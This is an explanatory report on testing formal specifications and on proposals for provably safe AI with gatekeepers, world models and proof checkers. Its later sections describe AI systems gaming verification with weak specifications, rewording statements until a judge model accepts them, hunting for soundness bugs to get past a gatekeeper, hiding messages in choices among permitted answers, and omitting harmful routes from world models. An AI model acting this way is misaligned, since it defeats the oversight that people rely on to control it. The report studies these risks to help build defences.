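DafnyCert automatically certified the specifications of 91.3% of 3,910 programs as strong or weak. A Claude agent then produced certificates for 336 of the remaining 340 for about $90, and the researchers did the other four by hand. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the same validator checks every certificate.

The certificates also show how unreliable labels can be. In one of the two source collections, people had labelled 185 specifications as strong, but 19 of those were weak. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single program, an AI model had labelled 359 specifications as strong, but 252 of those were weak.

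A specification that is weak in this sense is not always faulty. If you ask for any route between two cities, the specification should allow several answers. A specification that allows exactly one output can still be wrong, because that output can be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one such case when they compared the certificates with the human labels.

Someone who accepts a certificate still relies on Dafny, its solver and the validator. A certificate of weakness also relies on Dafny's compiler, because it requires running the programs. A certificate of strength assumes that at least one input meets the precondition. The validator looks for contradictory preconditions, which no input can meet, but can miss some.

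### Translating a specification back into English

Suppose a program should remove the first element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. Its contract is:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

This fully determines the contents of `c`, so the strength test can't find anything wrong with it. But it removes the last element instead of the first.

The example comes from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that uses two language models. The first translates the formal text into English without seeing the original requirement. Here, its translation said that `c` contains all the elements except the last. The second compares the translation with the requirement and judges whether they mean the same thing. Here, it found that the requirement was to remove the front element, while the translation described removing the last.

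The first model, the translator, must not be given the requirement, because a model given "remove the front element" tends to interpret the contract that way. When Amster and colleagues gave the translator the requirement, the share of faulty specifications the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

The tool was tested on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal text in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. About a third of the formal texts had been rewritten in ways that preserved the original meaning, such as merging two conditions into one, so a model could not do well just by detecting edits. The table shows the average of the percentage of faithful texts accepted and the percentage of unfaithful texts rejected.

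| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

The hints are a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mistake, which claimcheck's second model also gets.

Most of claimcheck's advantage in the averages comes from raising fewer false alarms. Its important weakness is that it missed 11.6% of the unfaithful statements on Lean, while the single model with hints missed 4.1%. The Lean items include subtle faults, such as a changed constant or a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to", and an English paraphrase may obscure these.

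Which method is better depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If 40 of 1,000 Lean statements were wrong and both methods performed as they did in this test, Claimcheck would flag 35 of the wrong statements and about 121 of the correct ones. The single model with hints would flag 38 wrong statements and about 283 correct ones. For someone who plans to rely on a few important theorems, the lower miss rate is probably worth the extra false alarms.

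Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than those in the benchmark. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than 80% of the unfaithful statements were negations of the right one, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest fault in the benchmark. They also cite an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand, in which translating back into English did clearly worse than showing one model both texts.

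The benefit also shrinks with better models. In all four languages, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal text came within a percentage point of a single call with hints when the judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Attacking a specification with wrong programs

DafnyCert's mutations are mostly small and mechanical. An AI system can instead read the specification, find a gap in it and write a wrong program that exploits the gap. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI attackers in this way while building formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The attackers did not see the maintainers' fix. When the verifier accepted an attacker's wrong program, the specification was sent back for revision.

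One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes an object from the database, Django should clear the object's primary key, the value that identifies its row. A shortcut for simple deletions did not do this. The fix is a single line, but the specification requires the code to clear the key, return the number of deletions the database reported, and send only one deletion request. It also requires the object to keep its key if the database refuses the request.

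The attackers wrote 20 programs against this specification. One skipped the reset, one cleared the key only when it wasn't zero, one tried again after the database refused, and one did the job and then looped forever. The tools could not translate one program, so 19 reached the verifier. It rejected 18 and accepted one, which cleared the key before the deletion and put it back if the database refused. That program was correct but did the steps in a different order, so none of the 19 attacks succeeded. As a patch to Django, it passed the test for the bug and the 40 tests for existing behaviour.

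An earlier version of the specification had failed against an attacking program that ignored the count returned by the deletion and read one from the database's own records instead. This needed no extra query in the formal model, but in Django it would take one, which the shortcut is supposed to avoid. Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that the program had no permission to read those records, rather than adding a clause against this particular trick. The change blocked every variant of it.

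The attackers reported no successful attack on 2,997 of the project's 3,002 specifications, but Ma and colleagues had kept revising specifications until the attacks failed. Only 56% of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote on its own passed, which is a better indication of what such an audit can find.

On average, only 3.9% of Claude's specifications let a buggy version of a function through. But 42.5% failed because they did not cover all the behaviour that the issue called for, often leaving out a function altogether. An attacker who tests only the functions in the specification won't notice that another one is missing, so the audit also needs somebody to compare the specification with the original request.

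When an attacking program passes the verifier, someone must still decide whether the program is wrong. Ma and colleagues run the program on the project's hidden tests, as they did with the reordered Django program. Such tests can be too lenient. In their results, Claude's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues, but this fell to 58.2% after excluding patches for which a search found an input where they behaved differently from the maintainers' fix. A wrong program could therefore pass the tests, and the specification that accepted it would look sound.

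The tests can also conflict with the request. In an issue about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reporter suggested capping certain thresholds at 1. The maintainers set the first threshold to infinity instead, and the hidden tests check for infinity. The formal specification follows the maintainers' choice, so a program that did exactly what the reporter suggested would fail it.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

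If a trusted specification already exists, you can test a new one by proving the two equivalent. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this in a Lean benchmark of 161 programming problems. An AI system reads an English description, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a human-written one that it did not see while writing its own. The system must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the human-written specification.

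A demanding way to test a specification is to try to prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by people. If the reference is right, no such proof exists for a specification that is too weak, too strong or about something else. People spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing it.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems work through the benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all the findings. Many of the references were too weak, for example because they did not specify how the program should behave on invalid inputs.

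A good specification can also fail a comparison with a sound reference. In 13 more problems, the English description had a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that it judged acceptable for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the references. The 159 figure rests on Claude's judgment and an inspection by Sosso and colleagues for evident errors, so it is less certain than the 67 figure, which rests on proofs.

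An equivalence proof can succeed merely because no program can satisfy either the reference or the new specification. The two are then logically equivalent, and Lean will accept the proof.

*VERINA* (2025), a competing benchmark, raises the more basic objection that anyone who already has a sound and complete reference has little need for a second specification. This is a good argument against equivalence proofs as an everyday test but a weaker one against using them in a benchmark, because a system that reliably matches references on 161 known problems may be more trustworthy on a new problem that has no reference.

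### Proving known facts

Stating what a specification should imply in a few cases is often easier than writing a complete reference. A sanity lemma is a short theorem proved only to test a definition. Trying to prove that 2 is prime, for example, would expose the error in Guu's `IsPrime`, which covered only the primes above 3. It is also worth proving that the definition excludes what it should, such as 1 and 4.

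In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this to programs. One problem is to sort the entries of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are. The list 7, 1, 3, 2 should become 2, 1, 3, 7. The first test is to prove that the specification accepts this input and output. The second is to try to prove that it accepts a wrong output for the same input, such as the unchanged list. If the second proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

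The study tested specifications for 164 problems, using an average of about 756 correct pairs and 10 wrong pairs for each. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed every test for 46 of the problems.

That low number partly reflects the difficulty of the proofs. With human-written specifications, the same model could prove all the correct pairs for only 50 problems. A missing proof therefore doesn't mean the specification is wrong. These models date from 2025, and stronger provers should reduce this problem.

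The wrong pairs eliminated no specification that had passed the correct ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which pass all the correct pairs are usually precise enough. Another possible reason is that the test was too lenient, since it required no proof when the model judged that a specification rejected a wrong pair.

A finite list of facts can't identify a definition completely. A definition of "prime" that wrongly included one huge composite number would pass every test on small numbers. General facts are better tests than single examples. For instance, a proof that every number above 1 has a prime factor would fail if the definition left out 2 or 3.

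### Comparing independent formalizations

When no trusted reference exists, a prover can still search for a case where two separately written formalizations disagree. Amster and colleagues describe a system that formalizes a statute, translates the result back into English, formalizes that English again, and uses a solver to compare the two formal versions.

Two versions can disagree without either being wrong. Ma and colleagues produced three formal specifications of the Django bug in different languages, and all three passed their checks. One covered a single object, the deletion request and the possibility of refusal. Another covered only the object's key and the count. The third covered every object in a batch but did not limit the number of requests. Comparing them would have been useful because each would have revealed something that another had left out.

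CLEVER's results suggest that disagreement is common. On 105 problems where Claude had not yet matched the reference, Sosso and colleagues asked it for every reasonable reading of the description. It wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched. Many of those references were faulty, so this doesn't measure how often Claude misreads a problem. But it shows that a second formalization will often lead to a discussion about the requirement instead of a quick confirmation.

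Agreement between two versions of a specification is less reassuring when AI systems trained on similar text wrote both, because the systems may overlook the same case, such as an empty list.

### Whether the tests remove trust

Each of these tests, except the strength test, compares the specification with a substitute for what its author wanted. The substitute may be a reference, a set of examples, a second formalization, the maintainers' fix, or an English requirement that a model reads. It can also be wrong, and half of CLEVER's references had arguable errors even though people had written and reviewed them. Testing the references would require another standard of correctness, which could itself need testing.

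The design of a test matters even when its verdict is exact. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and ran them through a program that checks every reachable state. The models were right 18.7% of the time when the prompt gave them the names the checker required, and 10.0% of the time when it did not. When passing also required some real behaviour and a property that ruled something out, the rate fell to 1.7%. The checker made no mistakes, but a specification of a system that never does anything satisfies many properties.

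In practice the regress can stop when a person can judge a concrete case, because the test replaces a hard question about all possible programs with an easy one about a single output. It takes some skill to read the ladder program's contract and notice what is missing, but anyone can see that a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 needs more rungs if the longest step is 1.

You can check a fault such as the ladder example yourself, so you don't need to trust the tool, agent or attacker that found it. If they find no faults, you have to trust that they searched well, so the test has mostly moved your trust from the specification to them. Tests are still worth running, because repairing the faults they find improves the specification.

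### Optimizing against the tests

Developers could use these tests to train AI systems by rewarding a specification only if it passes. This would close the easiest route that Tan and Yan and colleagues observed, but open others.

Consider the strength test. An AI system that writes both the ladder program and its contract can return 0 and promise exactly that:

```
ensures result == 0
```

Dafny will verify the program, and the contract is strong because it allows only one output, yet it is no more useful than the original contract. The test still measures strength, but rewarding strength doesn't push the system towards the right answer.

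A judge model has a different problem, because its mistakes become easier to find with repeated attempts. Claimcheck missed 11.6% of the unfaithful Lean statements. Suppose a system keeps rewording a wrong statement until the judge accepts it, and each version has an independent 11.6% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

1 − 0.884¹⁰ ≈ 71%.

Real attempts would not be independent. A judge might catch the same mistake every time, or a system might learn which wording the judge tends to accept and do much better than 71%.

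A fixed set of examples or attacking programs can also become less effective as a test, because a system could learn to write specifications that reject those particular programs and leave other gaps open. New attackers can look for those gaps, but they have to be about as capable as the system that writes the specifications.

None of these studies trained a model against its own test, so nobody knows how quickly such training would make the tests unreliable. Combining the tests should help. The contract `result == 0` passes the strength test, but it fails when someone tries to prove that the ladder with one rung at 463 needs 462 more. Claimcheck would probably flag it too. Developers could also keep one test out of training and use it only for measurement. If scores improve on the training tests but not on that one, the system is learning to pass the tests without writing better specifications.

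## What a verifier can support in claims of provably safe AI

Some researchers hope to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than the people who run them. A proof checker is attractive for this because its result doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so people could in principle accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust at all.

### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems, because even a superintelligent one can't do what is provably impossible. It proposes that graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesizers run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification.

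Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, write a specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI's help. AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. They point out that a checker can be tiny, citing one for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python. They expect neural networks to discover the algorithms but consider the networks too messy to verify, so other tools would turn the algorithms into ordinary code that can be verified.

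They think some specifications are quite easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But they also note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system that rejected every other code would have met that kind of specification, even though the valid code was easy to guess.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a more general framework. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors.) It has three parts:

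- The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the designers may not know the right probabilities.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the system's behaviour in the model, such as the probability of a harmful event.
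- The verifier calculates that number or puts a bound on it. The system passes if the result is in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part. Among verifiers, they rank highest those that produce a proof short enough for people to read. They consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which takes a few hundred lines. Their top-ranked specification would cover everything that humans want in every context, and they don't suggest that anyone knows how to write it. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match real harm closely until a capable system optimizes for it. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate to constrain such a system.

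### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a program that checks each of the system's outputs before it takes effect.

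The programme has since changed course. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs it. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI improved faster than expected, so the programme cancelled its machine-learning branch and moved that branch's £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page mentions microelectronics as another likely early focus.

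Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal methods have already worked there. In HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, systems with verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One of these systems was a helicopter that can carry a crew.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is close to the share claim. Part of the programme is to build tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

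### Three claims of growing ambition

How much a verifier can contribute depends on the claim. Consider first a parser, a program that reads a file and works out its structure, and the claim that it never reads outside its memory. Let Reads(b, t, x) mean that the parser, given file b, reads address x at step t. Let Owned(b, t) be the addresses that it may use at that step. The claim is:

for all b, t and x, if Reads(b, t, x), then x ∈ Owned(b, t).

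The definition of Owned has to treat each block of memory separately and exclude blocks that the program has released. If it covered all the memory of the surrounding program, a malicious file could make the parser read a password stored next to the file's data, and the theorem would still hold. But experts need to settle the definition only once for a programming language, and then every program in that language can use it.

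A more ambitious claim is that an AI agent never sends data outside a permitted set. This has two readings, because the set may contain recipients or data. If D is a set of permitted recipients, the claim is:

for every message k that leaves the machine, recipient(k) ∈ D.

Developers can prove this without analysing the agent's neural network. They can route all messages through a small gateway program that blocks every recipient outside D, and prove the theorem about the gateway. The theorem then holds whatever the agent tries to do. But if D includes a website where anyone can read what users post, the agent can still publish secrets there.

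If the permitted set contains data, the gateway can't simply search messages for secrets, because the agent could paraphrase or encrypt them. A better statement compares two runs of the system. Let View(u, s) be everything outsiders observe when the agent's public input is u and its secret input is s:

for all u, s and s′, View(u, s) = View(u, s′).

Outsiders then learn nothing about the secrets, because changing the secrets changes nothing they can observe. If the agent makes random choices, both runs have to use the same ones. View has to include the timing of messages, which seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover. The statement may also be too strong. An assistant that reads a private calendar to propose a meeting has to reveal that the calendar's owner is free at that time, so someone must decide which disclosures are acceptable.

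The most ambitious claim is that an AI system does not cause serious harm. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, one version is:

for every distribution μ that the world model allows, μ(the system causes serious harm by time T) ≤ ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition of harm. Roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends drug A, and the patient's outcome has a value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drug B would have led to 0.8. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3, even though the patient's outcome is the same. Somebody has to choose the default, the values of the outcomes, the alternatives to consider, and how bad a harm must be to count as serious. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point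 and admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

The table applies the five conditions for relying on a checked proof to each claim, using the recipient version for the agent.

| Condition | Parser stays in its memory | Agent sends only to permitted recipients | System causes no serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Accepts only valid proofs | Accepts only valid proofs | Accepts only valid proofs, including those about probabilities |
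| Axioms and hypotheses | Processor and memory work as described | The same, and every route out of the machine goes through the gateway | The same, and the world model allows for whatever may really happen |
| Definitions | Reading, owned memory | Message, recipient, leaving the machine | Harm, seriousness, cause, default |
| Formal statement | Covers every file and every step | Covers every message, with the right list D | Covers every harm that matters, over a long enough time |
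| What runs | The compiled parser matches the verified one | The gateway and its settings match the verified ones | The AI system, gatekeeper and sensors match the verified ones |

Even the claim about the parser depends on hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Why the harm claim depends so much on the world model

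Engineers can describe memory and gateways exactly because they build them. The harm claim also needs a model of things nobody designed, such as human bodies, markets and the people who read an AI system's answers. A mistake in that model can make the proof easier. For example, any AI adviser can be proved harmless in a model where nobody acts on advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of modelling errors. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

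(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1%, this guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. If q is one in a million and the system acts once a second, the guaranteed chance is about 92% over one day. The proof does not establish q, which has to come from experiments and judgment.

Estimating q from ordinary actions would also be a mistake, because a system that searches for plans the world model rates as safe and effective will tend to find plans it rates wrongly. This is much like specification hacking, except that the fault is in the world model.

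Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge the assumptions. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This second argument is less convincing because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read, whereas the proposal works best with a model that people can audit.

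One proposal for handling human behaviour is for the model to list everything a person might do and for the proof to cover every case. This avoids the need to predict what people will do, but it can make useful systems impossible to verify. If the model allows a person to do anything with a chemistry answer, hardly any useful answer can be proved harmless.

### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world is out of reach in the near term. One of his examples is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have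 failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk of failure to software. By these figures, perfect software would be well worth having, but it would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson thinks most supporters are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper also allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about that paper, but Dickson's reading is understandable because the 2023 paper refers to a guaranteed solution. A probabilistic bound can account for uncertainty the designers know about, such as a noisy sensor. But the bound holds only within the model, so it doesn't cover anything the designers left out.

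The sharpest disagreement is about modelling. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would hurt people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees doesn't predict it precisely, but that bound may be all a safety proof needs. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a cell, it can't infect a person. Because this specification is conservative, the check would wrongly reject some useful gene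 therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, although Ammann acknowledges that even the smaller check is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin could pass. Toxins would need a separate specification.

Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, makes the problem much easier. A biosafety board would draw up a list W of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would cover only the synthesizer:

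for every sequence q that the machine makes, q ∈ W.

This replaces a claim about harm with one about a permitted set, like the agent's list of recipients. The board decides what is harmless, and no proof covers its decision. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join several permitted fragments into a dangerous sequence. Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are safe for humans. But their 2023 paper describes AI design tools that produce only designs provably safe for humans, so the list looks like a more modest and practical proposal.

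Ammann also doesn't think the approach is suitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She suggests electricity grids and supply chains instead. In the discussion under her post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters.

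That complaint seems fair if the aim is to control a general-purpose AI system directly. But verified software can also make targets that such a system might attack, such as power stations, harder to break into, which is useful even if nobody can prove anything about the system itself.

A simple, trusted backup controller can remove the need to prove that some AI systems will stay safe far into the future. The verifier checks only that, over the next two steps or so, the system stays in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety. If the verifier can't confirm this, the backup takes over. This would suit a vehicle that can still brake in time, but it wouldn't help if the harm is immediate and irreversible, for example if the AI system publishes instructions for a weapon.

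Supporters also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, to catch cases where the world doesn't behave as the model predicts. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Monitoring makes sense if the guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong, but then "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues more broadly that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

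An older objection is that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes this argument from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This seems a smaller problem than the gaps in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate, but concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

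Dickson doubts that AI will help enough before it becomes dangerous. He accepts that it will improve theorem proving but sees little evidence that it can build the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft both and to search for surprising consequences, while people check the results. Since their exchange, AI has become far better at proving theorems, but the evidence on specifications is more mixed. In the SWE-PROOF project, specifications that an AI system wrote on its own often failed the audit, even though they covered Python programs, which are far easier to describe than a human body.

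Dickson's final point is that a buyer can't tell whether the DNA synthesizer on the bench is the one described in the proof, because it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods to confirm which system a proof belongs to. These can work if the hardware behaves as specified, so buyers still have to trust the manufacturer or somebody who has inspected the machine. Her 2026 programme thesis treats this as an open problem.

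### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Most proofs about neural networks concern small changes to the input. Suppose a network f correctly labels an image x₀. The typical claim is that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the label:

for every x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(f(x)) = label(f(x₀)).

Verifiers often prove this by calculating a range for each value in the network. The range may be too wide, but it never leaves out a possible value. In a toy example, the input x is between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.5, so the output is always 0.5. A verifier that treats the neurons separately gives each a range of 0 to 1. It then calculates an output range of −0.5 to 1.5 and can't confirm that the output is positive. If it divides the input range into quarters, the neurons differ by at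 most 0.25 in each quarter, so the output is between 0.25 and 0.75, which proves the claim. Real networks may need a huge number of such divisions.

The latest overview, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Eight teams had competed a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 problems included image recognition, malware detection and aircraft collision avoidance. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. One benchmark tested whether a network keeps a physical system stable, which is closer to a real safety claim, but its network had only 275 parameters.

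Hatfield-Dodds considers even a language model with a few billion parameters far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. Ammann largely agrees, which is why her proposal puts the proof in the gatekeeper and the world model. Another obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of dangerous advice, so a proof that small changes to a picture don't alter its label doesn't help decide whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous.

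The verdicts also provide less assurance than a Lean proof. Many methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result near a boundary may not hold for the network people run. Competition organizers can easily test a claimed counterexample by running the network. If a tool reports that a property holds, they count the result as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after testing a large sample of inputs, results that are unsound according to its own description.

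AI is making verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second, was written mostly by Claude Opus 4.8 over two months. That suggests verifiers will improve quickly, but people will have more reason to want a small program that can check the verifiers' answers.

### When the constrained system supplies the proof or the specification

An AI system behind a gatekeeper can in principle write its own proofs, because the gatekeeper checks each one against a fixed specification. But a capable system trying to get past the gatekeeper has a reason to look for bugs in the checker. In the May 2026 presentation *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura called the soundness of Lean's kernel essential for AI safety. Less than three months later, the kernel accepted the false Collatz proof.

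A soundness bug is worse in a gatekeeper than in mathematics, where people can recheck stored proofs after fixing the bug. Fixing a gatekeeper doesn't undo the actions it has already allowed, so it makes sense to require several independent kernels to accept a proof before any action is taken.

Even with a perfect checker, the system could send a hidden message through its choice among the actions that the specification allows. If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice of answer can carry 10 bits, and 1,000 such tasks can carry more than a kilobyte. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The gatekeeper would also have to hide how long the system took and withhold the proof, since one theorem can have many proofs. The approach could work for some mathematical and engineering problems,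 but most useful requests, such as writing a report, have many good answers.

The risk is much greater if the constrained system also writes the specification or the world model. Models rewarded for passing verification have already learned to write weak specifications, and a system deliberately trying to evade its constraints could be more subtle, for example by omitting one harmful route from a long world model. Tegmark and Omohundro keep the specification under human control, and Ammann opposes fully automating the world model for a similar reason.

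People would still need AI help with very large specifications. They could reasonably have separate AI systems look for flaws in the draft, decide for themselves which objections are right, and freeze the specification before the constrained system starts looking for proofs. The reviewing systems might miss the same gap, or deliberately leave it in. Ammann's list of open questions for the programme includes how far such help depends on the AI systems being aligned and reliable.

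Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system to translate mathematics into formal statements, counting a translation as correct if a prover can prove it and it is useful for proving other statements. The usefulness requirement rules out some trivial translations. But the method calls for particular caution because a statement that is slightly too weak can be both useful and easier to prove, so the training could teach the system to produce such statements.

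### What an honest claim would say

"Provably safe" leaves out what the proof is about. A company with a verified gateway could instead write:

> Version 4.1 of our gateway sends messages only to the 14 recipients on the attached list. Three independent proof checkers accepted a proof of this. We assume that the hardware and compiler work correctly and that the machine has no other outside connection. The proof does not cover what recipients do with the messages or what the timing of the messages reveals. Two engineers who did not write the specification reviewed it, and nobody changed it during the search for a proof.

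A reader can challenge each sentence of this, and a security team could test most of them. For a claim about harm, the company would also have to say how much it trusts its world model:

> In version 7 of our world model, the probability that the system causes a harm on the attached list within 30 days is at most 0.1%. We estimate, without proof, a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters.

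Adding these figures gives an upper bound of about 5.1% on the chance of a listed harm. A better proof that reduced the 0.1% to zero would still leave a bound of 5%, so the company should spend its next month on the world model.
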